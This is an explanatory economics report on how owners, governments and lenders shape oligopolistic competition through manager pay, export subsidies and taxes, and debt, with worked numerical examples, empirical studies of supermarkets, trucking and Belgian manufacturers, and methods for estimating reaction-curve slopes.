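Suppose that a unit is equally likely to cost 10 or 30, and that the owners must sign contracts before they know which. If both firms will have the same cost, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. A single weight takes the same percentage off the cost whether it is low or high, so a weight of 0.4 takes 6 off a cost of 10 and 18 off a cost of 30. Owners who knew the cost in advance would take off 18 and 14 respectively, so the contract makes managers too cautious when costs are low and too aggressive when they are high. If the two firms' costs are independent, the weight rises to 0.42. Owners therefore distort pay more when both firms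 face the same shocks, such as a change in the price of a shared raw material.

The number of firms also matters. For n firms with the same known cost, the equilibrium contract lowers the perceived cost of a unit by

(a − c) × (n − 1)/(n² + 1).

For a monopolist the reduction is zero, so the weight is 1. In the quantity market, the weight is 0.2 with two or three firms, 0.64 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred, and it tends to 1 as the number of firms grows. Distorted pay is therefore a feature of markets with a few large competitors, and an owner in a crowded market can ignore it.

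When firms compete on price, Scrimitore finds that each extra owner who softens a manager leads the others to soften theirs further, while each extra firm that pays on profit alone leads them to soften theirs less. The distortion in pay also depends on how similar the products are. It disappears if they are unrelated, because there is no rivalry to influence, and if they are identical, because competition drives prices down to cost. It is largest somewhere in between.

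### Paying for market share

In Ritz's model, owners who compete on quantity reward managers for profit and market share instead of profit and revenue. Ritz finds that this makes competition milder, even though a manager can gain share only at the rival's expense. With the running figures, each firm makes 30.9 units, the price is 38.1 and each owner earns 561, compared with 512 under revenue bonuses. Consumer surplus is 34.6 per cent higher than with profit-only pay, compared with 44 per cent higher under revenue bonuses.

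This is because a bonus for market share makes the manager cut output less when the rival expands. When the firms are about the same size, the share he gains by selling another unit hardly depends on the rival's output, so the bonus gives him no reason to cut back as the rival grows. Near the equilibrium, he cuts output by 0.41 units for each unit the rival adds, instead of 0.5. The other owner therefore gains less from a tough manager and appoints a milder one.

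If one owner rewards market share and the other rewards revenue, the first firm takes about 56 per cent of the market and earns 615, while the other earns 480. An owner therefore does better by rewarding market share, whichever of the two contracts the rival uses. The owners still face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would earn 711 if both paid their managers only for profit, but the dilemma is less costly. Contracts that reward a manager for beating the rival's profit work differently. Whether boards choose pay for strategic reasons is a question for field studies.

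### When managers bargain over their contracts

So far the owners have dictated the contracts. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let each manager negotiate how much the bonus rewards sales. Managers want a larger reward for sales than owners do, so the more bargaining power managers have, the more the firms produce and the less the owners earn. Before the negotiation, each owner decides whether to offer a sales bonus at all.

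Fanti and colleagues measure the manager's power on a scale from 0, where the owner dictates, to 1, where the manager does. When the firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, the owners still face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma as long as this power is below one third. Above that, there are two equilibria, one in which both owners offer sales bonuses and one in which neither does. If owner and manager have equal power, an owner who alone offers a sales bonus earns 600, less than the 711 from profit-only pay. But if the rival already offers one, matching it raises the owner's earnings from 100 to 227. Neither owner therefore gains by leaving either equilibrium alone, even though both earn more when neither offers bonuses.

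When firms compete on price, the owner wants a contract that discourages sales, and the manager bargains for one that discourages them less. A manager with enough power would turn the penalty for sales into a reward. Both owners then do better to pay managers on profit alone, and the small gain from softer managers disappears. Fanti and colleagues find that when only one owner offers a sales bonus, the level of managerial power at which it stops benefiting that owner is the same under price and quantity competition if the products are equally similar. That level is one third for identical products, as in the quantity market, but only one fifteenth for the less similar products of the price market.

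## A government's instrument: export subsidies and export taxes

A government can change how a firm competes abroad much as an owner changes how a manager competes, with the government as principal and the firm as its delegate. A subsidy on each unit exported makes the firm behave as though a unit cost less to make, while an export tax makes it behave as though a unit cost more. The firm maximises its own profit, but the government cares about national earnings, which are the firm's profit minus any subsidy paid or plus any tax collected.

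James Brander and Barbara Spencer published the standard model in 1985. Brander (1995) explains in *Strategic Trade Policy* that it has one firm from each of two countries, and both firms sell all their output in a third country. This simplifies the calculation because neither exporting country has domestic customers to consider or imports to put a tariff on. The government announces its subsidy before the firms choose their outputs.

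### When exporters compete on quantity

Without a subsidy, each firm in the quantity market makes 26.7 units and each country earns 711. If the price is a minus total output, and a unit costs c at home and c* abroad, Brander gives the best subsidy per unit as

s = a/4 − c/2 + c*/4.

With the running figures, this subsidy is 25 − 10 + 5 = 20 per unit, which covers the home firm's whole unit cost. The firm expands to 40 units, its rival cuts back to 20 and the price falls to 40. The firm makes a profit of 1,600, of which taxpayers have paid 800, so the country earns 800. An owner gets the same results by paying a manager on revenue alone, because a manager who ignores costs has the same reaction curve as a firm whose government pays them.

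The subsidy itself only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. The country's gain of 89 comes from the rival's smaller output. The shareholders gain 889, so they have good reason to lobby for a subsidy even when the country gains little from it.

The best subsidy is also larger when the home firm's costs are lower. It would be 25 at a unit cost of 10 and 15 at a unit cost of 30. Brander remarks that the firms that "need" help against foreign rivals are the worst candidates for it.

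If the other government also subsidises, each government's best subsidy is 20 minus a quarter of the other's, so both pay 16 a unit. Each country then earns 512, and the two governments are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the two owners. The customers who benefit are all in the third country. If the exporting governments could make a binding agreement, each would tax exports at 20 a unit and earn 800.

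### When exporters compete on price

Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (1986), found that under price competition the best policy is generally an export tax rather than a subsidy. The tax leads the home firm to charge more, and the home country gains because the rival then charges more too. In the price market, the best tax for a government acting alone is about 3.57 a unit, and the country then earns 1,429 instead of 1,422. If both governments act, each taxes exports at about 3.64 a unit. In each case, prices and earnings are the same as when owners use pay to make their managers softer.

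The taxed firm does not share in the gain unless the government returns the tax revenue. With the one-sided tax, the firm's profit falls from 1,422 to 1,250, while the government collects 179. A subsidy of the same size would raise the firm's profit to 1,606 but leave the country 19 worse off. A firm will therefore ask for a subsidy in either market, so its request is not evidence that a subsidy would help the country.

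The sign flips because a subsidy makes a firm produce more, while a tax makes it charge more. Eaton and Grossman trace both results to the difference between how foreign firms respond and how the home firm expects them to respond. Their result, which Brander writes out in symbols, amounts to

best subsidy = home output × fall in the home price per extra rival unit × (actual displacement − expected displacement),

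where displacement is the number of sales the rival loses for each extra unit the home firm sells.

In the quantity market, the home firm takes the rival's output as fixed and so expects no displacement, but the rival actually cuts half a unit for each unit the home firm adds. The best subsidy is 40 × 1 × (0.5 − 0) = 20. In the price market, the home firm takes the rival's price as fixed. It expects that if it cuts its own price, the rival will lose half a sale for each sale the home firm gains. The rival actually cuts its price too and loses only 0.286 of a sale. The best subsidy is 50 × ⅓ × (0.286 − 0.5) = −3.57, which is a tax. If the home firm's expectation were right, the best policy would be free trade.

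### Choosing a policy without knowing how firms compete

A government has to know how the firms compete before it can use either result to choose a policy. Brander considers it at least as plausible that real firms compete on price as on quantity, and thinks it may be hard to tell even whether to subsidize or tax exports. The markets in this report's running examples show what a government loses by choosing wrongly.

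| Home government's policy | National earnings, quantity market | National earnings, price market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 711 | 1,422 |
| Subsidy of 20 a unit | 800 | 1,152 |
| Tax of 3.57 a unit | 677 | 1,429 |

The subsidy of 20 gains 89 if the firms compete on quantity but loses 270 if they compete on price. A government should prefer this subsidy to doing nothing only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the firms compete on quantity. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, its best policy is a subsidy of about 3.7, which has an expected gain of about 5, or half of one per cent.

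A government could instead subsidise capacity. *Strategic Trade Policies with Endogenous Mode of Competition* (Maggi, 1996) models firms that build capacity and then set prices. The outcome resembles quantity competition when capacity limits matter a lot and price competition when they matter little. Maggi finds that a capacity subsidy can raise national income in either case, and suggests that governments may be tempted to intervene even when they know little about the industry.

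Research subsidies may also be safer than export subsidies. In Spencer and Brander's *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), governments set subsidies, firms then choose how much to spend on cutting their costs, and finally they choose outputs. The two firms' research efforts are strategic substitutes, so subsidizing one firm's research discourages the other's. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger extended the model in 1994 to research with uncertain results. Brander reports that they found research efforts to be strategic substitutes whether firms compete on quantity or price, as long as research lowers a firm's expected cost without changing how much that cost varies.

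In both markets, the machine that cuts a firm's unit cost from 20 to 15 is worth less to the foreign firm if the home firm also has one. Its value falls from 189 to 178 in the quantity market and from 260 to 254 in the price market. A home firm with lower costs takes sales from its rival, which then saves money on fewer units. The home firm already allows for the effect of its research on later prices, so the government only has to consider how the rival will change its own research in response.

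A research subsidy can still start a subsidy race. Spencer and Brander find that each producing country has a reason to subsidise but that the countries are jointly worse off when they all do.

### What can weaken or reverse the case for a subsidy

The best policy depends on the number of home firms, even when all firms compete on quantity, because a subsidy makes home firms compete harder with each other as well as with foreign firms. Suppose two home firms face one foreign firm in the quantity market. Without a subsidy, each firm makes 20 units, so home output is already the 40 units the government would choose, and the government should do nothing. With three home firms, home output is 48. The best policy is then a tax of 6.7 a unit, which brings home output back to 40 and raises national earnings from 768 to 800. Adding foreign firms strengthens the case for a subsidy.

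Free entry by foreign firms can also favour subsidies. Suppose any foreign firm can enter the quantity market for 100. Foreign firms enter until each earns just enough to cover that cost, which happens when the price is 30 and each makes 10 units. Without a subsidy, six foreign firms enter, and the home firm also makes 10 units and earns 100 before any entry cost of its own. A subsidy of 10 a unit raises the home firm's output to 20 and keeps one foreign firm out, while the price stays at 30. The country earns 200 after paying for the subsidy. Free entry also weakens the case for a tax under price competition, because a higher home price attracts new firms instead of leading existing ones to charge more.

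Raising a dollar of tax revenue costs the economy more than a dollar, because taxes discourage work and investment. Brander cites estimates between $1.17 and $1.56, whereas the figures so far assume a cost of exactly a dollar. At $1.17, the best subsidy in the quantity market falls from 20 to 6.5 and the country's gain falls from 89 to 14. A subsidy of 20 would then lose the country 47. If raising a dollar costs more than $1.33, every subsidy loses money for the country. Foreign shareholders also weaken the case for a subsidy, because their share of the profits is not national income. If they own more than a quarter of the home firm, no subsidy is worth paying.

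Helping one export industry may also hurt another. Avinash Dixit and Gene Grossman considered several export industries that draw on the same fixed pool of scientists. If a subsidy lets one firm expand, that firm takes scientists from the others, which then lose profits to their own foreign rivals. When the industries are alike and all receive the same subsidy, the country gains nothing. An estimate for one industry at a time will therefore overstate the benefit of subsidies.

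The importing country may retaliate. Spencer (1988), in *Capital subsidies*, points out that a tariff of $1 a unit exactly cancels an export subsidy of $1. If the importing country answered the subsidy of 20 with a tariff of 20 on the home firm's goods, each firm would go back to making 26.7 units. The home government would pay out 533, which the importing government would collect, and the home country's earnings would drop from 711 to 178. Export subsidies on most manufactured goods were in any case illegal under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that then governed world trade. Brander notes that the ban did not extend to research subsidies, which may be why governments used them more.

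A subsidy also has to come before the firms' decisions if it is to change them. Calvin Carmichael pointed out in 1987 that the order is sometimes reversed. He quoted testimony from a former chairman of the United States Export-Import Bank, which subsidises foreign purchases of American goods, that exporters such as Boeing set their prices before the bank decided on its support. In Carmichael's model, when the government moves second, its best policy is to offset an excessive price with a subsidy. The firm knows this and raises its price, and the subsidy rises by a dollar for every dollar the firm adds. The country would lose nothing by abolishing the programme.

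### A test on memory chips

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, applied a model of this family to the 16K memory chip, the first on which Japan became a large exporter. They *calibrated* the model, choosing its numbers so that it reproduced actual prices and sales, and then simulated other policies. They studied a closed home market, which could make firms tougher abroad much as an export subsidy does. Chip makers learn by producing, and although often 95 per cent of chips fail at first, the share that work rises with experience. A firm with guaranteed sales at home therefore gains experience and lowers its costs, which makes it a stronger competitor in export markets. Leahy and Neary (2010), in *Oligopoly and Trade*, credit Paul Krugman with showing in 1984 that protecting a home market can raise exports when costs fall with output.

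American firms complained that Japanese electronics companies, which both made and used chips, bought from one another and shut out foreigners. Baldwin and Krugman could not verify this directly, but American firms made about 72 per cent of chip sales outside the United States and Japan and only about 13 per cent of those in Japan. Their model reproduced that gap only with a hidden barrier equal to a 26 per cent tariff.

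| Simulated outcome | Closed Japanese market | Open Japanese market |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 |
| American firms | 6 | 7 |
| Japanese welfare | 698.4 | 738.9 |
| American welfare | 1,651.8 | 1,828.5 |

No Japanese firm would have entered if the country's market had been open, so protection created an export industry. It also left Japan's welfare, measured as consumer surplus plus profit, about 5 per cent lower than under free trade. Firms in the model enter until profits are close to zero, so protection brought Japan almost no profit to offset the higher prices its customers paid. When Baldwin and Krugman simulated a trade war in which each country blocked the other's chips, both countries did worse than with Japanese protection alone.

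The model fits the industry only with awkward assumptions. Under ordinary quantity competition, the gains from experience would have allowed only about two firms to be profitable, but the market had nine large ones. Baldwin and Krugman therefore assumed much gentler competition. In their model, an American firm expects total sales in its home market to rise by 3.8 units for each unit it adds, compared with 1 under ordinary quantity competition. They could not estimate what American firms expected in Japan, so they used the same number there, and the size of the hidden tariff depends on that choice. They also kept these expectations fixed when they changed the policy in the model. They call the study preliminary and say that the effects of protection would be much less striking if they had overestimated the cost advantage of large producers.

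## A firm's instrument: debt that makes it compete harder or more gently

Borrowing can change how a firm competes even if its lenders give it no instructions. In a company with *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. If the company earns less than it owes, the lenders take all of it and the shareholders get nothing, however large the shortfall. When shareholders of an indebted firm decide how it should compete, they therefore consider only the outcomes in which it can repay its debts.

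In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986), Brander and Lewis showed that debt can work as a commitment. They compare the firm to a football team that is losing late in a game and takes risks it would normally avoid, because it can't do worse than lose. In their model, two firms first choose their debts. Each then chooses its output, knowing both debts but not how strong demand will be. Managers act for the shareholders throughout.

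If a firm owes D and its operating profit (revenue minus production costs) turns out to be R, its shareholders receive R − D or zero, whichever is larger. They want to expand output until the gain from another unit averages zero over the outcomes in which the firm can repay its debt. A larger debt removes the worst of those outcomes from the average. Another unit usually earns least when demand is weak, so the average rises and the shareholders want more output.

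The effect reverses if doing more raises profit most in bad times. Brander and Lewis suggest advertising as an example, because it may win more extra sales in a weak market than in a strong one. Shareholders who ignore the weak market then want less advertising. If luck changes only a fixed cost, such as the rent, debt has no effect on output.

### Borrowing in the quantity market

Suppose the price in the quantity market is equally likely to be 80 minus total output or 120 minus total output, and the firms choose their outputs before they find out which. Firms without debt plan for the average of 100, so each makes 26.7 units and expects to earn 711, as before.

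Suppose firm one borrows money, pays it out to its shareholders and owes the lenders 400. Its shareholders then plan for the high-demand case, 120, which moves its reaction curve from 40 − q₂/2 to 50 − q₂/2. Firm two has no debt and stays on 40 − q₁/2. The curves cross where firm one makes 40 units and firm two makes 20. When firm two makes 20, firm one can earn at most 400 if demand is low, and all of that would go to the lenders, so its shareholders have no reason to plan for low demand.

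If demand is high, the price is 60 and firm one earns 1,600. If demand is low, the price is 20 and it earns nothing, so its expected value is 800. The lenders foresee that they will receive 400 only half the time, so they pay just 200 for the promise, and the owners do not gain at their expense. The shares are worth the other 600. The gain of 89 comes from firm two's smaller output, as it did when the owner paid a manager on revenue alone. If firm two did not know about the debt and made 26.7 units, firm one would make 36.7 and be worth only 611.

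Debt gives an owner less control than a pay contract does. A debt of 50 would change nothing, because firm one could repay it even when demand was low. Even a very large debt can only make shareholders plan for the highest possible demand, so its effect on output depends on how much demand varies. If demand could be 90 or 110, firm one could raise its value only to 778. A monopolist has no strategic reason to borrow. If demand could be 80 or 120, a monopolist that borrowed enough for its shareholders to ignore low demand would make 50 units instead of 40, and its value would fall from 1,600 to 1,500.

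If both firms borrow enough, each plans for 120, makes 33.3 units and is worth 444. When demand is low, the price is 13.3, which is below the unit cost, and each firm loses 222 before paying any debt. The example assumes that lenders bear this loss in an indebted firm and shareholders bear it in a firm without debt, whereas Brander and Lewis avoid the question by assuming that operating profit is positive even in the worst outcome. Lenders pay less for the debt because of this possible loss, so the owners bear the cost in the end. Even so, an owner whose rival has borrowed is better off borrowing too, because the firm is then worth 444 instead of 400. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and customers benefit because the average price falls from 46.7 to 33.3.

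Firms run by their lenders would instead plan for low demand, because lenders receive a fixed sum in good times and whatever the firm earns in bad times. If lenders who were owed at least 400 ran both firms, each firm would make 20 units and be worth 800, the same as if both had a single owner. Neither firm's owners would hand over control alone, because a firm run by its lenders would be worth only 178 against an indebted rival run for its shareholders. Brander and Lewis suggest that a few lenders who finance a whole industry could help its firms collude.

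The commitment also fails if the firm and its lenders can easily rewrite the debt. Once firm two has settled on 20 units, cutting firm one's output from 40 units to 30 would raise its value by 100, to 900, so its shareholders and lenders could cancel the debt and share the gain. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) finds that the chance to renegotiate may destroy debt's value as a commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally does not when one side knows more than the other. The lecture notes *Capital Structure and the Product Market* point out that publicly traded bonds are hard to restructure because they usually have many small holders.

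### When firms compete on price

In *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, a comment on Brander and Lewis's article, Showalter (1995) found that under price competition, debt raises prices when demand is uncertain and lowers them when costs are uncertain. Shareholders plan for the good outcome in both cases, so they charge more when that outcome is high demand and less when it is low costs. Under quantity competition, they would produce more in either case.

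Suppose that each firm's sales in the price market equal a base of either 95 or 105, with equal chance, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If firm one owes 1,500, its shareholders set its price as if the base will be 105. Firm one charges 48 and firm two responds with 47. Firm one's value rises from 1,422 to 1,428, and firm two's rises to 1,458. If both firms borrow, both charge 48.3 and each is worth 1,464.

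Firm one needs a very large debt to make a small gain. It would earn about 1,290 even if demand were low, so debt affects its price only once it owes roughly nine tenths of its value. More uncertainty would not necessarily help. If the two figures were 80 and 120, firm one with debt would set too high a price, 52, and be worth 1,408.

Now suppose that demand is certain but a unit costs firm one either 15 or 25. With the same debt of 1,500, its shareholders plan for a cost of 15, just as the manager did when a quarter of his bonus was based on revenue. Prices and profits are the same as under that contract, so firm one should avoid the debt if firm two will be in the market anyway.

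| Market and what is uncertain | Who borrows | Outputs or prices | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, demand 80 or 120 | Neither | 26.7 and 26.7 units | 711 and 711 |
| | Firm one | 40 and 20 units | 800 and 400 |
| | Both | 33.3 and 33.3 units | 444 and 444 |
| | Both, with lenders in charge | 20 and 20 units | 800 and 800 |
| Price, demand 95 or 105 | Neither | 46.7 and 46.7 | 1,422 and 1,422 |
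| | Firm one | 48 and 47 | 1,428 and 1,458 |
| | Both | 48.3 and 48.3 | 1,464 and 1,464 |
| Price, firm one's unit cost 15 or 25 | Firm one | 44 and 46 | 1,392 and 1,352 |

Like the revenue bonus, this debt can keep firm two out if entry costs 1,400. Unlike the bonus, it doesn't reduce the owner's monopoly profit, because it affects firm one's price only if firm two enters. If firm two stayed out, firm one would earn enough to repay 1,500 even with high costs. Its shareholders would then have no reason to ignore the possibility of high costs, so the firm would charge the ordinary monopoly price.

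Showalter (1999), in *Debt as an Entry Deterrent Under Bertrand Price Competition*, finds that a monopolist can use debt to deter entry when costs are uncertain. When demand is uncertain, debt can't deter entry, and the monopolist borrows to make competition gentler after entry. *Endogenous market structures and the optimal financial structure* (2010) finds that if any number of firms can enter and they compete on price, a firm should borrow moderately when costs are uncertain but should not borrow when demand is uncertain. This is because, as with export taxes, a high price does little good if it attracts new competitors.

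### Debt in a negotiation

Debt can also make a firm tougher in bargaining. *Capital Structure and the Product Market* describes a firm that negotiates with a single buyer over a good worth more to the buyer than it costs to make. The two sides share only what is left after the firm pays its lenders, because shareholders would gain nothing from a deal that did not cover the debt.

Suppose the surplus from trading is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, both sides learn the amount before they bargain, and they split equally whatever exceeds the firm's debt. Without debt, each side expects to gain 25. If the firm first promises lenders 33.3 and pays what it borrows to its shareholders, its value rises to 33.3 and the buyer's expected gain falls to 11.1. But a third of the deals now fall through because they are worth less than the debt. The notes list models in which firms use debt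 in this way against labour unions and against regulators, who set higher prices for an indebted utility.

### A firm short of cash invites attack

So far, failure has mattered only because shareholders ignore it, but a rival may also try to cause it. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) start with investors who threaten to stop funding a firm if its results are poor. The threat motivates managers to work harder, but it also gives rivals a reason to hurt the firm's results.

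In the original quantity market, where demand is certain, suppose that firm two's lenders will close it if it earns less than 500 this year. If firm two makes its usual 26.7 units, firm one can push its rival's profit below 500 by making 34.6 units. This costs firm one 63 this year, but next year it will be a monopolist and earn 1,600 instead of 711. If the lenders would tolerate any profit above zero, firm one would have to push the price down to cost and give up its entire profit of 711. More patient lenders therefore make an attack more expensive, but they also weaken the discipline on managers. The best contract in Bolton and Scharfstein's model balances these two effects.

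The risk of failure may also make the indebted firm itself more cautious. Brander and Lewis acknowledge that managers who fear for their jobs might cut output when debts are high, which would reverse the result. They also leave out taxes, which favour debt, and the costs of bankruptcy. They add bankruptcy costs in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly* (1988). If the cost is fixed, a firm with more debt still has a reason to produce more. If it is proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows.

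### Evidence from supermarkets, factories and trucks

In theory, therefore, debt can make a firm either tougher or softer, and Povel and Raith (2004) list published models of both effects. Much of the early evidence comes from *leveraged buyouts*, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money that the company has to repay.

Chevalier (1995), in *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, studied buyouts of American supermarket chains in the late 1980s. Supermarkets suit such a study because the same chains compete in many separate local markets. When a chain announced a buyout, its local rivals' share prices tended to rise. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in places where a large proportion of the existing supermarkets had gone through buyouts. Both findings suggest that debt made the chains softer competitors. But rivals' share prices would also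 rise if investors expected the rivals to drive the indebted chain out of the market, which would not benefit the chain's owners.

Prices help distinguish these explanations. In *Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (1995), Chevalier found that prices rose after a buyout where the chain's rivals were also heavily in debt. Prices fell where the rivals were few and had little debt, and these cuts were associated with the indebted chain leaving the local market. The price rises fit Showalter's case of uncertain demand, while the cuts look more like the attacks in Bolton and Scharfstein's model. Neither pattern shows that the buyers took on debt to influence rivals, and the entry results suggest that debt would have been a poor way to keep competitors out.

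Phillips (1995), in *Increased Debt and Industry Product Markets*, compared prices and output with debt in four industries whose firms had sharply increased their borrowing. In three of them, output was lower when the industry's average debt was higher, the opposite of Brander and Lewis's main prediction. In the fourth, where rivals had little debt and new firms could enter fairly easily, output was higher. Phillips also looked at executives' pay and found evidence that managers had stronger reasons to serve shareholders after the increase in debt. This makes it harder to defend the prediction by arguing that managers were ignoring their shareholders.

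These comparisons have a selection problem, because firms choose when to borrow. *Capital Structure And Product Market Rivalry* (1995) finds that firms were more likely to increase their debt if they had unproductive plants and belonged to highly concentrated industries. A firm with unproductive plants might have cut its output even if it had not borrowed more.

Trucking offers a cleaner test of what debt does. *Survival of the Fittest or the Fattest?* (Zingales, 1997) compared American trucking companies by how much debt they had before the government deregulated the industry around 1980, so the new competition cannot have caused their debts. Companies with more debt were less likely to survive than equally efficient companies with less debt, and the effect was stronger in the part of the industry with less competition. They also invested less and charged lower prices after deregulation.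 The low prices could be a sign of toughness, but the lower investment and the failures suggest that the companies were short of money. Because they had borrowed before deregulation, the study provides little evidence on whether firms borrow to influence rivals.

Later work on French trucking supports the view that a shortage of cash is itself dangerous. Barrot's *Trade Credit and Industry Dynamics* studies a reform that limited how long customers could take to pay trucking firms. Compared with similar firms that the reform did not cover, the truckers' probability of default fell by 25 per cent, mainly among firms that had been short of cash, with no offsetting fall in profits. The study is about late payment rather than borrowing, and it does not show that rivals had been attacking the weaker firms.

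Output has risen after some more recent buyouts. *Is Private Equity Good for Consumers* finds that companies bought by private equity firms sold more units and introduced more new products in the categories where they faced more competition. It also cites a 2011 study by Boucly and colleagues of 839 French buyouts, after which the companies' sales, investment and debt all grew more than those of comparable firms. Since a buyout also changes who owns the company and often how it is run, these increases cannot be attributed to debt alone. To show that owners borrow for strategic reasons, a study would have to find that they borrow more where debt should make rivals back off and less where it should provoke them, after allowing for taxes and the risk of bankruptcy.

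## Finding out from data how rivals react

Managers' pay, export subsidies and debt help a principal only if the principal knows which way the rival's reaction curve slopes. In a real market, someone has to estimate that slope, usually from records of the firms' past actions. The obvious method, checking whether one firm did more or less in the periods when its rival did more, can easily give the wrong sign.

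### Why the obvious regression fails

Suppose demand in the quantity market changes from year to year, so that the price is 80, 100 or 120 minus total output, and both firms know the year's demand before they choose. In every year, an extra unit from firm one would lead firm two to make half a unit less, so outputs are strategic substitutes. But each firm makes 20 units in a weak year, 26.7 in a normal one and 33.3 in a strong one. A regression, which fits the best straight line through these points, gives a slope of +1, making outputs look like strategic complements.

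The regression fails because demand shifts both reaction curves at once. Each observation is a point where the two curves cross, and as both curves shift, these points do not trace out either one. Economists call this the *simultaneity problem*.

Even when demand is steady, the regression can give the wrong slope. If only the two firms' unit costs vary, independently and by similar amounts, the estimated slope is −0.8 instead of the true −0.5. If demand also varies, typically by twice as much as each firm's cost, the estimated slope is zero and the firms seem to ignore each other. In the price market, changes in demand again produce a slope of +1, although the true slope is +¼. Two rivals' actions may therefore rise and fall together whether they are strategic substitutes or strategic complements.

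To find firm two's reaction curve, an analyst needs an *instrument*, something that changes firm one's action but does not enter firm two's payoff. Suppose firm one's supplier raises its prices, so that firm one's unit cost goes from 20 to 26 while firm two's stays at 20. Firm one cuts its output by 4 units, from 26.7 to 22.7, and firm two expands by 2, from 26.7 to 28.7. Dividing firm two's change by firm one's gives the correct slope, −½. A rise in the price of a material that both firms use would not work, because firm two would also be reacting to its own costs.

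### Cost changes that reach only some firms

Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019), in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, use this idea to study Belgian manufacturers. Firms in the same industry buy their materials from different countries, so a change in import prices raises some firms' costs more than others'. The paper's 2018 manuscript uses 64,823 observations of yearly price changes from 1995 to 2007, along with the prices of each firm's domestic and foreign competitors.

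When competitors raise their prices by 10 per cent, a firm whose own costs have not changed raises its price by 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. The published summary gives about 4 per cent, which matches an estimate that requires a firm's responses to its own costs and to its competitors' prices to add up to one. An ordinary regression gives 3.2 to 4 per cent. It understates the response here, partly because accounting data measure costs badly, but it overstated the response in the invented price market, so an analyst can't correct an ordinary regression by assuming that it always errs in the same direction.

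The method assumes that competitors' import costs affect a firm's price only through the competitors' prices. A boom in demand for a product could break this assumption by raising both its price and the price of its materials. Amiti and colleagues therefore replaced the import prices that Belgian firms paid with the prices that eurozone exporters charged elsewhere, and the response was slightly stronger, at about 6 per cent. They also assigned firms to random industries, and the response to competitors in those industries was close to zero.

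When competitors' prices rise by 10 per cent, firms with at least 100 employees raise their own by 6.5 per cent. For smaller firms the estimate is a cut of 0.5 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a cut of about 4 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. Amiti and colleagues conclude that small firms ignore their competitors. They may be right, but the data are also consistent with a moderate response in either direction.

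The principal's own size also matters, because Amiti and colleagues weight each competitor's price by its market share. If a large rival has 40 per cent of the market and the principal has 30 per cent, the principal accounts for half of the sales of that rival's competitors. When the principal raises its price by 10 per cent, the rival raises its own by about 3.2 per cent. If the principal has only 2 per cent of the market, the rival raises its price by about 0.2 per cent. A small firm therefore has little to gain from a softer manager, even when its large rivals respond strongly to competitors' prices in general.

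### When prices rise together but outputs are substitutes

A positive response in prices does not prove that the principal should choose a softer delegate. Suppose the firms face the same customers as in the price market but choose outputs and let prices adjust. Each firm's best output is then 60 minus a quarter of its rival's output, so outputs are strategic substitutes. The table shows what happens when firm one's unit cost rises from 20 to 35 and firm two's stays at 20.

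| | Firms choose outputs | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Firm one's price | 52 to 59 | 46.7 to 54.7 |
| Firm two's price | 52 to 54 | 46.7 to 48.7 |
| Firm one's output | 48 to 36 | 53.3 to 39.3 |
| Firm two's output | 48 to 51 | 53.3 to 57.3 |
| Change in firm two's price per 1 on firm one's | +0.29 | +0.25 |
| Change in firm two's output per unit of firm one's | −0.25 | −0.29 |
| Better manager for firm one | Tougher | Softer |

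In both columns, prices move together and outputs move in opposite directions. An analyst with price data would probably conclude that the firms' choices are strategic complements, while one with output data would conclude that they are strategic substitutes. The slopes in the two columns are so close that an analyst could hardly distinguish them with real data. The analyst therefore has to find out which decision the firms fix in advance. A firm that prints a price list for the year and makes whatever customers order is choosing a price, while one that plants a crop and sells it for whatever price it can get is choosing a quantity.

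The Belgian estimates don't show which kind of competition the firms are engaged in, because the method of Amiti and colleagues allows for both. That suits their purpose of explaining how exchange rates affect prices, but someone choosing a delegate also needs to know how the firms compete.

### Calculating the slope from estimated demand

An analyst who has no suitable cost change to study can estimate demand from prices and sales, assume a form of competition, and calculate the reaction curves. Amiti and colleagues note that studies of single industries, such as cars, coffee and beer, typically adopt a model of demand and competition tailored to the industry. But the chosen model may determine whether the curves slope up or down before the analyst looks at any data.

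In a quantity market with identical products, firm two's curve slopes down if

P′ + q₂ × P″ < 0,

where P′ is the change in price for each extra unit of total output and P″ is how fast P′ itself changes. Straight-line demand sets P″ to zero. Since P′ is negative, the curve has to slope down, and with a constant unit cost its slope is −½ whatever numbers the analyst estimates. The sign is open only if the formula lets the data determine how demand curves, which is hard to measure when prices have stayed within a narrow range.

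Other common formulas are just as restrictive. If demand has constant elasticity and every firm is too small to affect the market, firms never respond to competitors' prices. Amiti and colleagues also describe a model in which a few firms choose outputs and customers switch more readily between products within an industry than between industries. In its simplest version, a firm's percentage response to a 1 per cent rise in its competitors' prices is

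(ρ − 1)S / (1 + (ρ − 1)S),

where S is the firm's market share and ρ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily customers switch within the industry. If ρ is 6, a firm with a fifth of the market responds by 0.5 per cent and one with a fiftieth by 0.09 per cent. The data can change the size of the response but can't make it negative. An analyst should therefore calculate the slope with several demand formulas and trust the sign only if at least one of them could have given the opposite answer.

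### Correlations from company accounts

Some finance researchers use a shortcut that needs only company accounts. *An empirical analysis of strategic competition and firm values* (Sundaram, John and John, 1996) introduced this "competitive strategy measure". Researchers usually calculate it by dividing the change in a firm's profit by the change in its sales, then correlating the result with the change in its rivals' sales. They treat a positive correlation as a sign of complements and a negative one as a sign of substitutes. The measure imitates the definition in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, which is based on marginal profit.

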